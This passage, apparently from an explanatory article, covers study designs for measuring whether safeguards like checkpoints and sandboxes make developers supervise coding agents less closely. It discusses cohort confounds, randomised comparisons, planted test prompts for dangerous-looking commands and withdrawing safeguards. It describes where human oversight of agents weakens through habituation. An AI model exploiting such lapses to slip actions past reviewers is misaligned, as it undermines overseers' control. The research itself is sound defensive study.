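Since E − T + S is always 0, the analyst can add any number to a and c, subtract it from b, and get the same predicted rates. For example, suppose users start at 30 percent and gain 2 points for each month of experience. The data would look the same if experience had no effect, everyone's rate rose by 2 points each calendar month, and each monthly cohort was 2 points lower than the one before. More data can't distinguish between these two explanations, so the analyst has to assume something about one of the effects, for instance that cohorts don't differ.

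A sudden change is easier to interpret than a gradual one. If approval rates jump in June among both new and experienced users, growing experience is an unlikely cause. But if users respond slowly to a safeguard launched in June, their response can look like part of an existing trend.

This problem affects other studies of experience. Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index found that long-standing Claude users attempted higher-value tasks and were more likely to get successful responses. But according to The Decoder, the index acknowledges that cohort effects probably played a part.

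*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyses 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 people. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 percent fewer inline comments. The paper attributes the rise to experience rather than the passage of time. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period, so a general loosening of standards is unlikely. However, the agents may have improved. The typical size of the code changes stayed flat, but size is a weak indicator of quality.

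### Comparing users with equal experience

An analyst doesn't need to separate all these effects to measure a safeguard's effect. It is enough to compare users who signed up at the same time and differ only in when they received the safeguard. In this invented example, everyone signed up in March, and a random half received checkpoints in June:

| Auto-approve rate | June, before the launch | September | Change |
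|---|---|---|---|
| Users with checkpoints | 30% | 39% | +9 points |
| Users still waiting | 30% | 36% | +6 points |

Users with checkpoints gained 9 points and the waiting group gained 6 through ordinary experience, so checkpoints added 3. An analyst who saw only the users with checkpoints and attributed their whole gain to the checkpoints would overstate the effect threefold.

If everyone had received checkpoints in June, the analyst could compare the March cohort with people who signed up in December. They also went from three to six months of experience, but did so between March and June, before checkpoints existed. If their rate rose by 6 points, the estimate would again be 3. This comparison assumes that the two cohorts would have behaved alike and that nothing else differed between spring and summer.

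Months are also an incomplete measure of experience, because a safeguard can lead people to use the agent more. Suppose users in the waiting group ran 120 sessions each between June and September and gained 1 point for every 20 sessions, while users with checkpoints ran 150 each. At that rate, the 30 extra sessions would account for 1.5 of the 3 points, and extra practice would not explain the other 1.5.

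The company should still report the full 3 points, because checkpoints caused the extra sessions. Comparing people with equal session counts after the launch can only supplement that figure, because people who run 150 sessions without checkpoints may be unusually keen users.

To study habituation, the analyst should also count the prompts each person has seen. Someone who works in a sandbox may run many sessions but see few prompts, while someone without one may see dozens in an afternoon.

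### Planting prompts in everyday work

A company could plant approval prompts for dangerous-looking commands in its developers' ordinary work to measure how closely they read such prompts. Developers would agree in advance to occasional unannounced tests. The program would discard any approval of a planted command so the command could not run, and then notify the developer that the prompt was a test.

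The company should place each planted prompt at a random position, for example after 5, 20 or 50 ordinary prompts. If it also counts prompts across sessions and follows up everyone it assigned, faster clickers being more likely to reach the later positions could not explain a difference in responses between positions. Randomising who has the safeguard as well would show whether the safeguard makes people less vigilant after the same number of prompts.

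Planting several kinds of command would help identify why users miss them. If people with a file sandbox miss more dangerous file commands than people without one, but catch just as many unwanted emails, they may be relaxing only where the sandbox protects them. If they also miss more of the emails, they may be relying on protection they don't have. If misses rise with the number of prompts whether or not people have the sandbox, habituation is a more likely explanation.

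Tests can also change the behaviour they measure, because someone who has just approved a fake deletion will probably read the next few prompts carefully. Each developer should therefore see very few tests, and developers with and without the safeguard should see them equally often. If each developer sees one planted prompt, a study needs about 775 developers in each group to have 80 percent power to detect a fall in the catch rate from 17 to 12 percent.

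### Withdrawing the safeguard

If people relaxed because of a safeguard, they should supervise more closely after losing it. Suppose the company withdraws checkpoints in September from a random half of the users who received them in June, and tells them so. Two weeks later, the auto-approve rate is 37 percent among users who lost checkpoints and 39 percent among those who kept them. Withdrawing checkpoints has therefore reversed 2 of the 3 percentage points they added. Ordinary learning would not produce this difference, because the agent is just as reliable for both groups.

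The notice could itself make people more careful by reminding them that agents make mistakes. To control for this, the company can give the same reminder to users who keep checkpoints. Permission rules that users forget to delete may outlast the safeguard. A recovery is therefore evidence of risk compensation, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against it.

The test is harder to interpret with an automated reviewer because withdrawing the reviewer brings back permission prompts after a long break. Experiments by Vance and colleagues suggest that the break alone may make people read the prompts more closely at first. Checkpoints avoid most of this problem because they don't remove prompts.

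Withdrawing a safeguard can also be more dangerous than delaying its introduction, because people may already rely on it. The company should give clear notice and exclude work on production systems. Withdrawing the safeguard secretly would put users at risk without testing anything useful, since people who think they are still protected have no reason to change their behaviour. A fixed trial period, like the car insurer's monitoring programme, avoids taking away a safeguard that users expected to keep.
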